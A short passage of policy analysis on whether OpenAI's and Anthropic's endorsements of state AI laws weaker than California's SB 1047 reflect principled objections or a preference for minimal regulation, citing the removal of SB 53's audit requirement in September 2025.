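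Every state law that OpenAI or Anthropic endorsed was weaker than SB 1047, so their support is consistent with either a sincere objection to the disputed provisions or a desire for as little regulation as possible. Only their response to a strict law without those provisions could distinguish these motives, and no state passed one.

The audit requirement in SB 53 comes closest to showing that opposition continued after the disputed provisions were removed. It created no liability for misuse and did not stop anyone from publishing a model, and its delay until 2030 addressed the main objection to SB 1047's audits. Legislators still removed it in September 2025, in amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed to "opposition concerns". The committee did not identify who had asked for the change.
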